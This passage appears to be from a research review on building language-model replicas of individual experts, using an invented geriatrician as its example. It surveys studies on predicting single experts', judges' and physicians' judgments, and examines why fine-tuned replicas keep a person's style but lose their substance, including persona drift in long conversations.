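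Claude Sonnet 4 was best at picking the real reply, averaging 76% where guessing would give 25%. It scored 90% on the novels and 84% on Telegram, but only 54% on the microblogs. Writing a reply was harder for the models than picking one. When GPT-5 had to choose between a model's reply and three wrong ones, it chose the model's at most 48.5% of the time on average. The highest average rating for similarity to the real reply was 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

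Of the six abilities the benchmark tests, models did best on vocabulary and consistent opinions and worst on tone and memory, so even in this test they imitated style unevenly.

The high scores on novels are weak evidence about real people. The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so the models had probably read them in training, and other language models wrote the wrong answer options. The selection of microblog questions also favoured replies that resembled the person's earlier posts more than the wrong options did. On 50 of these questions, GPT-5 scored 60% and the majority vote of three human annotators scored 66%, a difference of only three answers.

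### What carries over to professionals

For a replica of a professional, the relevance of the material probably matters more than the amount. Twins predicted political attitudes best when they had other political answers, and personality best when they had personality questions. Hallam's articles on blood thinners may help a replica predict her judgment about a new patient on blood thinners, but help little in predicting when she would send someone home from hospital. She may still be easier to predict than a member of the public, because she has written at length about the subject people want her judgment on.

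The pull towards the average should carry over too, because it comes largely from the base model. It also appears when the personal material is ordinary writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tried to predict personality scores from people's texts and found that many models stayed close to what they would guess about people in general, although their average error was low.

The scores for members of the public do not apply directly to a replica of one doctor. Medical training gives doctors shared knowledge and rules, so they may differ from one another less than the public does. If so, a model that gave the standard answer would score even higher. Someone testing only a replica of Hallam also cannot calculate a correlation across people, and has to rely on the cases where she and her peers disagree.

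Predicting professional judgment also requires more of a model than predicting most survey answers. A survey question usually concerns one opinion, whereas Hallam has to weigh a patient's falls, kidneys, memory and home life against one another. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats the 85% as strong evidence about a narrow aspect of a person, the answers they record on questionnaires and set tasks.

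## How well do models predict one expert's professional judgments?

Models have so far predicted individual experts' judgments only modestly well, and there is much less evidence on this than on how well they predict the public's survey answers. Researchers have trained a small language model on a few of an expert's scores, fitted statistical models to single judges' rulings, and compared general models with panels of judges and doctors. None of these researchers trained a language model on one expert's collected writings and then tested it on new cases that the expert had answered in private. The Dennett replica's developers did use one man's writings, but they tested whether readers could pick out his answers.

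### Nine experts and their scores

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well models predict individual experts' judgments. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents for a 2025 competition. They used six criteria: technical validity, specificity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, market size, and whether anyone needs the product. For each expert, Lin and colleagues used a few scored proposals for training and the rest for testing.

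The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In its bare form it saw only the proposal and a description of the criterion. Lin and colleagues then tried adding examples of the expert's scores to the prompt, fine-tuning with LoRA, and model editing. Model editing changes selected weights to insert a particular piece of knowledge while trying to leave everything else the model knows intact. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the expert's score exactly. These are the results for six of the nine experts, with the average for all nine:

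| Expert | Bare model | Examples in prompt | LoRA | Model editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| Average of all nine | 16.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 29.4% |

According to *MBA* (2026), which uses the competition's scoring scheme, five of the criteria have four possible scores and one has five. If the nine experts used the same scales, someone guessing at random would match them about 24% of the time. By that baseline, LoRA raised the match rate for expert D from far below chance to nearly twice chance, but it hardly changed the rate for A, and no method reached chance for E.

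Model editing beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, but never by more than five points. LoRA beat editing by more than 25 points for expert D. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing can make small adjustments when an expert's scores are already close to the base model's, but that experts whose scores differ more need fine-tuning.

### Why the bare model did worse than chance

The bare model did worse than chance for eight of the nine experts. Its scores were off by two points or more 54% of the time, while random guesses on these scales would be that far off at most about 52% of the time, whatever scores the experts gave. This suggests that the model's scores were at the wrong general level, perhaps much higher than the experts' or much lower.

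Training can correct the overall level of a model's scores without teaching it how an expert tells a good proposal from a bad one. If D gives most proposals a 2, a model that learns to answer 2 will often match D. Lin and colleagues don't report how well a constant answer would have done, or how often the experts agreed with one another. LoRA's gains may therefore come more from learning how severe each expert was in general than from learning the expert's particular views. Ahn and colleagues drew this distinction for survey answers.

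The results for the separate criteria raise the same doubt. Under model editing, average accuracy was between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues argue that a model can judge the first three largely from the proposal's text, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgments. But a model that merely lacked knowledge should do about as well as random guessing, and 4% is far worse. Market size also fits badly in the first group, since Lin and colleagues elsewhere list it among the criteria that often require outside knowledge.

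The samples were also small. Expert C's percentages are consistent with 1 correct score out of 43 for the bare model and 16 out of 55 for LoRA, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same items.

### Stated criteria that lowered accuracy

Lin and colleagues had also given the experts a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each criterion, and why they would give certain scores to some sample proposals. The editing results above used only the background. When Lin and colleagues added the experts' descriptions of how they scored each criterion, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for D and rose by two points for A. The average loss was 3 points, and one expert's model lost 13. Adding the sample proposals with the experts' explanations as well brought the average loss to 5 points.

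This result matters for systems such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which rely on written descriptions of how someone works. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts couldn't put much of their judgment into words. That explains why the criteria might not help much, but not so well why they did harm, since an incomplete description should usually be better than none.

The criteria may have been inaccurate. The experts wrote them after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying their scores in hindsight or describing standards that had since changed. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight scores, and the paper doesn't give the number.

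If that retest rate is typical, even an excellent model would often miss. Suppose an expert gives her usual score with probability p and otherwise picks one of three other scores at random. Her retest rate is then

A = p² + (1 − p)² / 3

With A at 0.375, p is about 0.56, so a model that always gave her usual score would match about 56% of her scores. By that standard, the 46% for expert D would be quite good. This is a rough guide, because the experts' real changes were all by one point and D may have been more consistent than the others.

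The method probably also contributed to the poor result. Researchers developed model editing mainly to insert facts, rather than accounts of what makes an invention original. A small model may also make poor use of a long description. Lin and colleagues did not try putting the criteria into the prompt of a large current model, which is how most builders would use them. Still, the result agrees with the tutoring experiment in which GPT-4o did worse when it followed a framework based on expert tutors' own account of their method. Before relying on an expert's description of her method, a builder should check whether it improves the replica.

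A single example raised average accuracy under editing from 16% to 22%, and later examples added less. The gain from one edit also depended on which example Lin and colleagues used, ranging from about 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Thirteen French judges

Judges leave a better record than most professionals because they publish decisions on many similar disputes. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases. It lists factors they may consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but doesn't rank them.

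Thirteen judges had each made more than 300 of the rulings. Zambrano built a model of each of these judges and a general model from the other judges' rulings. France makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so the study uses pseudonyms such as Orillon and Kochias.

The method is closer to judgmental bootstrapping than to a replica that writes its own answers. A language model read each decision and extracted facts, including what each parent requested, which parent the child preferred, and whether either parent had a history of abuse or addiction. Standard statistical classifiers then used these facts to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

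The abstract compares a score of up to 92.85% for the single-judge models with 82.63% for the general model. Both scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to the three outcomes, so a model can't score well by always predicting that the mother would win, as she did about two-thirds of the time. But the scores come from different cases, the first from 63 of Orillon's rulings and the second from 2,376 rulings by the judges in the general pool.

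Zambrano also tested the general model and each single-judge model on the same judge's held-out rulings, which is a fairer test. With one type of classifier, the single-judge model did better for all 13 judges, by an average of 5.3 points. With two other types, it did better for 9 of the 13, with average leads of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The general model had learned from thousands of rulings and each single-judge model from a few hundred, so a judge's own record seems to contain information that a much larger general record lacks.

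That information may not all be about the judge. Most of the 13 sat in a single city, so their models could have learned the habits of the local court or the circumstances of local families. Siblings are another possible problem, because the data set counts a separate ruling for each child, and the 13 judges' 6,962 rulings came from only 3,807 cases. Zambrano describes holding back a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, rather than a fifth of the cases, so one child's ruling could have gone into training and a sibling's into the test. The judge's own model would then in effect have been trained on the answer, while the general model would not, because it learned only from other judges' cases.

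The test sets were also small, with 62 to 165 rulings per judge. The first type of classifier scored 85% on the rulings of Kochias, who sat on the island of Réunion, when trained on Kochias's own record. It scored 92% on the same rulings when trained on the record of Faubers, a judge in Besançon in eastern France. This gap is more likely due to chance than to Faubers's record being a better predictor of Kochias's rulings.

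The facts given to the models came from the judges' written decisions. A judge who has decided that a child should live with the mother may write more about the father's drinking than a judge who decided the other way. Predicting rulings from these descriptions is therefore easier than predicting them from what the judges read and heard before deciding.

### Influences that judges don't mention

Published decisions may also leave out something that influenced the judge. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he was guilty of aiding the atrocities if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

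Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that favoured overturning it. Some read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. The defendant's character was meant to be irrelevant to the legal question, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent.

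The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no reliable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times, followed the precedent and showed no reliable response to the defendant's character. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Law students in the same experiment made decisions similar to GPT-4o's.

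None of the judges mentioned sympathy when they explained their decisions, so Posner and Saran think fine-tuning a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it to consider sympathy or other influences that judges don't state.

Posner and Saran's argument is strongest when opinions leave out a fact that influenced the judge. If a judge never records that defendants apologised, a model trained on the opinions can't learn that apologies help. But many opinions probably mention an apology without giving it as a reason. From enough of them, a model could learn that this judge tends to rule for defendants who apologise, much as lens modelling can detect that a doctor gives weight to an irrelevant fact. Posner and Saran accept that fine-tuning might produce such a statistical association, but they distinguish it from considering sympathy. The association would be enough for a prediction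 test if it held in new cases.

The experiment doesn't show which judges were swayed by the defendant's character, because each judge saw only one version of the case and the 35-point difference is between groups. Building that influence into a replica of one judge, and checking that it belonged there, would require the judge's answers to pairs of cases that differed only in the defendant's character. Even then, mistakes would complicate the comparison, since three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction although their explanations suggested that they meant to uphold it.

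Written instructions did not make GPT-4o more like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's later good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 whichever version of the case it was given. Told to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should respond to more than formal rules, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent. A builder who knew that a judge sympathized with repentant defendants might therefore find it hard to reproduce that sympathy by describing it in a prompt.

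Six other models gave mixed results. Sympathy somewhat influenced Llama 4 Scout's decisions but not Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-4.1 came close to the judges at one temperature but tended to go against the precedent at a lower one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of good character because it received only summaries of the longest documents. But by their own description, those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

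### The legally correct answer and the judge's answer

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated another experiment with GPT-5 in place of the 61 federal judges. A passenger had been badly injured in a car crash, and a court had assessed damages of $750,000 for her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. In half of the versions they sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the other half they sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived.

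GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges were reliably swayed by which party was more sympathetic. The judges seem to have disliked Kansas's cap on compensation. Kansas law was the correct choice for 46% of them, but only 31% chose it. Posner and Saran think that many judges found it unjust to limit compensation for someone so badly hurt. They also point out that the South Dakota standard allows discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate decisions.

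GPT-5's perfect score would make it a poor replica of these judges. There were only two possible answers, so if GPT-5 had decided the same version of the case as each judge, it would have agreed with the judges 52% of the time. A program that always chose Nebraska would have agreed with them 69% of the time.

Some older models, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time. As base models get better at law, they may become worse starting points for a replica of a judge who bends the rules to reach a fair result. Material about the judge might correct this, but neither experiment gave the models any. Posner and Saran say in *Judge AI* that there is no evidence about how fine-tuned models decide cases.

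### Twenty-five physicians

Whether a model's match rate with an expert is good depends on how often colleagues agree with each other. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among 25 US physicians, who each chose between two courses of action in the same 50 cases. Both options in each case were medically reasonable but favoured different values. In one psychiatric emergency, holding the patient against their will would prevent harm but override their wishes. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because the answer depended mainly on medical evidence.

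Pairs of physicians agreed on anywhere from 38% to 82% of the cases. The average follows roughly from the panel's kappa, which was 0.244. The order of the two options was random, so chance agreement should be close to 50%, and the average agreement is then

pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ) = 0.5 + 0.244 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62

If Ruth Hallam had been a typical member of the panel, a replica that matched her on 62% of the cases would have predicted her views no better than a randomly chosen colleague. That colleague's rate of agreement with her is the peer baseline. These cases were designed to divide doctors, so her baseline for routine prescribing would be much higher.

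Suppose the replica matched Hallam on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. It would predict her judgments much better than a colleague who agreed with her on 38%, but it would be better to ask a colleague who agreed with her on 82%, if one were available.

Much of this range may be due to chance, however. The 25 physicians form 300 pairs. If every pair had the same underlying agreement rate of 62%, most would still agree on anywhere from about 48% to 76% of a sample of 50 cases. A tester who wants to compare the replica with the colleague most like Hallam should therefore choose that colleague using one set of cases and measure the colleague's agreement with Hallam on another.

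Chandak and colleagues asked each physician about each case only once, so nobody knows how often the physicians would have repeated their own answers. Without that rate, we can't tell how far above 62% a replica could get.

They also gave the cases to 12 language models and told them to answer as an experienced physician. Each model's usual answers matched those of individual physicians on 28% to 76% of the cases. The models agreed with one another more often, on 60% to 92%. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, and the models were no less consistent on dilemmas that divided the physicians. A replica of Hallam that had no relevant information about her might therefore give its base model's answer every time, even on a question that divides her profession.

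The base model's priorities could matter too. Chandak and colleagues estimated from their choices how much relative weight each model and the physicians as a group gave to four values. The physicians gave 44% of the weight to patients' autonomy, their right to decide for themselves. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave it between 6% and 13%. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on which values the reviewers thought each option served. But the models closest to the panel and furthest from it stayed largely the same when eight physicians who had helped to write or approve the cases relabelled the options without seeing the original labels. If Hallam cares about her patients' wishes as much as the panel did, a builder would probably have more to correct starting from GPT-5.2 than from Gemini 3 Pro, whose priorities were among the closest to the physicians'.

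## Why can a replica keep the style and lose the substance?

A person's style shows in every sentence they write, but their judgment on a question shows only where they have dealt with a similar one. A model given an article on blood thinners by Ruth Hallam, the invented geriatrician, can learn how she writes about any subject, but it can learn her views only on blood thinners. This imbalance is one cause of drift, which is when a replica's substance departs from its target's. Drift can also come from the way companies train language models, and it can grow during a long conversation.

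### The Individual Turing Test

The Individual Turing Test is the clearest comparison of methods for building replicas. Guo and colleagues ran it with one volunteer and ten years of the volunteer's private messages. The volunteer answered 30 questions about daily life, such as what news they had seen recently, and 30 about opinions, such as whether they cared more about facts or opinions when reading the news.

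Five replicas, all built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same questions. One was fine-tuned with LoRA. Two left the model unchanged and searched the messages, one by retrieval and the other through a memory system. The last two each combined LoRA with one of those searches. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

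The acquaintances put the volunteer's own answer first most often, and it did significantly better than the best replica, which combined memory with LoRA (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred the answers of the replica with memory and no fine-tuning to the volunteer's own. Among the acquaintances, the replicas compared as follows:

| Comparison | How often the acquaintances ranked the first higher |
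| --- | --- |
| Retrieval with LoRA against retrieval alone | 69% |
| Retrieval with LoRA against LoRA alone | 61% |
| LoRA alone against retrieval alone | 61% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly supplies style and helps most with everyday questions, while retrieval and memory supply substance and help most with opinions. In one of their examples, when asked whether they preferred big cities or small ones, the volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The LoRA replica replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!" Both replicas without fine-tuning leaned towards big cities, like the volunteer, yet the acquaintances ranked their answers slightly below the LoRA replica's evasion.

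The evidence that results differ between the two kinds of question is weaker than the evidence for the overall ranking. Every significance test that Guo and colleagues report pools the everyday questions with the opinion questions. The evidence for the difference is a chart, a few examples and measures of word overlap. The replicas without fine-tuning used more of the words in the volunteer's real answers, but they also tended to write longer answers, which will contain more of almost any set of words. In one example, about films, the LoRA replica chose mysteries and science fiction while the retrieval replica chose action and fantasy. Guo and colleagues don't give the volunteer's own answer, so we can't tell which replica had the right opinion.

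A study of one person and one small model also can't establish a general rule. In *TwinVoice*, models worked from a person's history without fine-tuning and were better at keeping opinions consistent than at matching tone. Losing the substance before the style may therefore be a particular risk of fine-tuning.

### What the training loss rewards

Fine-tuning lowers the training loss, in which a verdict counts no more than any other token. Suppose one of Hallam's answers is 200 tokens long and a single token, "wait", gives her verdict. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the extra loss over the whole answer is

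ln(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce. If the model learns her vocabulary and rhythm well enough to save 0.1 nats on every token, it saves 200 × 0.1 = 20 nats. In this example, a modest improvement in style is worth about 31 times as much as getting the verdict right.

The example somewhat undervalues the verdict, because later tokens depend on it too. If Hallam waits, she then arranges for a nurse, and if she prescribes, she then gives the dose. But these later tokens teach the model little about how she decides, because during training it predicts each token from her real earlier tokens. By the time it reaches the nurse, it has already read "wait" and needs to know only what usually follows that word. Reasons that come before the verdict teach it more, because a model that knows what matters to Hallam will predict them more accurately. If this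 reduced the loss by 0.2 nats on each of 40 tokens, the total gain would be 8 nats, still less than half the gain from style.

Once the model has learned Hallam's style, most of the remaining improvement may have to come from learning her judgment. That takes many varied cases, and with a small corpus, further training may just make the model memorise particular answers.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern like the one the arithmetic predicts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real people's news comments, book reviews, emails and other responses, and gave it profiles of most of them. Another language model scored how well its responses captured the main points of what each person had actually written. The average score fell from 9.5 out of 100 before fine-tuning to 6.5 after. The fine-tuned responses imitate people's tone well, but they are too long and "frequently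 hold opposite opinions". Wu and colleagues noticed this by reading the responses and don't report how often it happened. Each model had to imitate many people, so a model trained on one author might do better.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had more success with fine-tuning in *DEBATE*. They recruited 2,832 Americans to discuss disputed topics, such as euthanasia, in groups of four, and built a digital twin of each participant. Fine-tuning three small models on participants' messages brought the twins' stances closer to the real ones, even on topics outside the training data. Fine-tuning probably worked better here because each twin's input already included the participant's opinion on the topic and a written justification. The model had to learn how people express and defend a known opinion, whereas a replica facing an out-of-corpus case has to work out what the opinion would be.

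A similar gap between manner and content appeared in 2023, when developers were training small models to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that the imitations impressed human raters but had gained little ability on tasks their training data didn't cover well. The small models had learned ChatGPT's confident manner without its knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because a replica of Hallam could have all the medical knowledge it needs and still disagree with her.

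Training can also change how a model writes without much changing a preference it shows when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-weight models through the stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged which of two stories was better. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with an outside model, they became 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other. But no trained judge's measured preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

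This is only indirect evidence about replicas. The models were trained to be assistants, so there was no particular person whose taste they could have learned or failed to learn. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured a single preference, using stories from ten prompts. Other habits of judgment did change. After training, a story's length and its position in the pair influenced the judges more.

### Where the corpus is silent

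If Hallam's corpus doesn't settle a question, most of the replica's verdict has to come from the base model. Peng and colleagues compare the base model to a prior, a starting estimate that evidence about the person then shifts. Too small a shift would explain why their digital twins stayed closer to the bare model (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people (0.252).

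A prior can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the base model gives a 90% probability to stopping blood thinners in dying patients, or odds of 9 to 1. Hallam's articles contain hints that are three times as likely to come from a doctor who would continue the drug than from one who would stop it. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the probability of stopping is still 75%. At a low temperature, the replica will recommend stopping every time, and the hints will have no visible effect. Language models don't necessarily combine evidence this neatly, but a replica could similarly learn something true about Hallam and still give the standard answer.

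More personal material doesn't always make a replica more accurate. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis in which digital twins were 76.5% accurate with demographic facts alone and 75.7% accurate with 500 of the person's own answers. As in the other survey studies, how closely the material relates to the question probably matters more than how much of it there is.

Written instructions can make a replica look more individual than it is. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in separate sessions, first without personas and then with them. The personas made the self-descriptions more varied in half of the model-task combinations and more stable in three-quarters, but they didn't restore the connection between self-description and behaviour in any model. A replica told that Hallam is cautious might describe itself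 as cautious but still prescribe as freely as before.

### The pull of assistant training

Most replicas start from a model that its developer has already trained to be an assistant. The developer first trains a model to predict text, then uses further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and solve problems correctly. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects a model's ability to predict people. They collected records of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments and calculated the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses.

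Models almost always predicted people less well after post-training. The effect was small, but it has grown in newer models. In the Qwen family, the average loss from training a model to follow instructions rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people rely on shortcuts and make mistakes that post-training may remove. Telling the models about a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results made almost no difference.

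These results don't show which way the models moved, but other studies suggest a shift towards agreement and cooperation. In the experiment by Chuang and colleagues, twins without fine-tuning came to agree with one another much more than the human groups did. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers corresponded less well to people's when one answer was more socially acceptable, and that the twins seemed to favour that answer.

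Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside a model. Models that play the user of a chatbot tend to cooperate until the task is finished, whereas real users often get confused or lose trust and leave. The researchers had a model reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted its average internal activity on the assistant's side from that on the user's, which gave a direction that represents acting as a user. This direction pointed away from most assistant traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, although the relationship was modest.

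Adding this direction to the model's activity made its messages shorter and more casual. The model also predicted that users would give up in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it was hardly any better at predicting when a particular user had given up. In a tutoring test, adding the direction exaggerated users' behaviour and risked hiding the differences between them. Making a replica less like an assistant therefore doesn't necessarily make it more like its target.

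For a professional, the damage could be considerable. Hallam might tell a colleague bluntly that a prescription was a mistake. Her replica may still open with "First things first", but then give the arguments on both sides and back down when the colleague objects.

### Fading in long conversations

A replica that relies on instructions can also lose its persona as a conversation goes on. The instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they may influence each new answer less. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other.

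Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured how personas fade over more than 100 rounds of conversation. They had seven models play eight fictional characters. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. Another model rated the character's knowledge, style and consistency, and all three declined, especially when the user wanted practical help. The characters' personality scores also moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The conversations were well within the models' input limits, so the models still had their persona instructions.

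Style faded along with knowledge in this experiment, so users might notice this drift more easily than drift from fine-tuning. Very few real conversations last that long, and a replica of a living person may behave differently from a famous fictional character. But people who consult a professional's replica usually want practical help, and the personas faded most when giving it.

How far a model drifts also depends on the kind of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied models with no assigned persona in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally distressed users. A replica could therefore drift towards something other than the standard assistant, for example when a frightened patient confides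 in it.

Sometimes a persona seems to fade because of a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. He first suspected that repeated automated messages had worn the persona away, but the software had been supplying the persona only at the start of each session. When he supplied it with every turn, the agent never failed in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation. When he reproduced the fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, and it failed as often after one automated message as after 15.

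The fault could also be hard to see. After the user objected, the agent sometimes went back to chatting normally, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents that seemed to have recovered who they were, only one still answered as Paul. He tested the agents' identity, not their judgment, but the same fault in a replica of Hallam could leave users consulting a general assistant under her name.

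Reminding a model of its persona reduces drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used a second model to identify which behaviours had changed and write a specific correction.

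These figures measure how closely each simulated student's later behaviour matched its behaviour at the start of the conversation. If Hallam's replica misrepresented her from the beginning, the same method would help it keep misrepresenting her in the same way. Asking the replica about itself is not a reliable check either. Leins and colleagues note that models can describe a persona correctly while their spontaneous behaviour drifts from it.

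### Retrieval

Drift that comes from training or from gaps in the corpus needs other remedies. Retrieval is the easiest, and the hybrids' success in the Individual Turing Test suggests that it works well alongside fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues varied how many years of messages their best hybrid could use. Its word overlap with the volunteer's real answers increased until it had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and fell slightly, possibly because the oldest messages were out of date. A builder could date Hallam's texts and favour recent ones when they conflict.

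Retrieval is most useful when Hallam has stated a position that fine-tuning failed to teach. It does less for out-of-corpus cases.

### Training on decisions

A builder can also change what the training rewards. Wu and colleagues' method, HumanLM, trains a model to describe a person's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, as well as to write the response. A second model scores each description against what the person actually wrote, and further training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Hallam's replica could score highly for recognising that she would wait until someone supervised the tablets, however it worded this.

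HumanLM's average score was 13.2, compared with 10.4 for a similar method that scored only whole responses and 6.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. All three scores are low, but people noticed an improvement too. Wu and colleagues asked 111 participants to respond to a Reddit post about a personal problem and then compare their response with those of three models, which did not include the ordinary fine-tuned one. HumanLM's response was most similar to their own for 41% of participants, against 31% and 28% for the other two models.

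Models can also be trained on records of people's choices. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on choices from an earlier collection of psychology experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, which is more than post-training usually worsened them. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base model for digital twins, it did worse than GPT, perhaps because its underlying Llama model was weaker. Training on many people's choices may teach a model how people usually decide without helping it tell one person from another. Evidence on training with one professional's decisions is limited to small tests such as the nine-expert study, where LoRA doubled the average match rate, but the model may mostly have learned how severe each expert was.

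Another option is to keep ordinary fine-tuning and give more weight to the tokens that depend on the person. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, calculate the weight of each token as

weight = log p(token | person's history, question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

and keep it within fixed limits. The weight is high when the history makes the token much easier to predict. In tests of writing abstracts, reviews and posts as a particular person would, the method improved word overlap with the person's real text by more than 10% on average.

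However, the formula does not separate substance from style. If Hallam's articles raise the probability of "wait" from 0.2 to 0.6 and the probability of opening with "First" from 0.01 to 0.8, "wait" gets a weight of 1.1 and "First" gets 4.4 before the limits apply. A builder who cares about her verdicts would have to mark them by hand, or train on short records containing only the case, the verdict and the fact that decided it. The verdict would account for a much larger share of the loss in a 20-token record than in a 200-token answer.

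### Correction and abstention

The target can supply judgments that the corpus lacks. If Hallam sees her replica prescribe a blood thinner to a man who forgets his tablets, she can say what she would do and which fact decided it, and the builder can add both to the material the replica searches. This should fix the answer for similar patients, but there is little evidence about how widely such corrections help. COLLEAGUE.SKILL accepts corrections, but its developers haven't tested whether they improve its answers to other cases. The 87% reduction in drift came from corrections that were written by a model and applied only to the next reply. A builder could test whether Hallam's corrections help with other cases by having her correct the replica on half of a set of new cases and then running a prediction test on the other half.

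When neither the corpus nor a correction covers a case, the replica should abstain. Its confidence is an unreliable guide to when this applies, because a base model can give the standard answer a high probability without any information about Hallam. The amount the corpus changes the answer might be a better signal, and the builder can measure it by applying Zhang and colleagues' comparison to the verdict alone. If the replica gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 with and without Hallam's material, the answer may be only general advice, and the replica could label it that way.

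This signal would sometimes be wrong, since her articles may support the answer the base model would give anyway. A search for a relevant passage would catch some of these errors. Testers would also need to ask the replica for a provisional verdict on every case, including those it declines, to check that it matches Hallam more often on the cases it answers.

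## Whose permission is needed to make a replica?

In the United States, a company that sells advice under a living expert's name generally needs that expert's permission. If it copies how the expert makes decisions but sells the replica without the name, it may not need permission from anyone. Employees have even less control, because their employer usually holds the emails and documents that a replica would draw on, and often owns the copyright in them.

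### Grammarly's Expert Review

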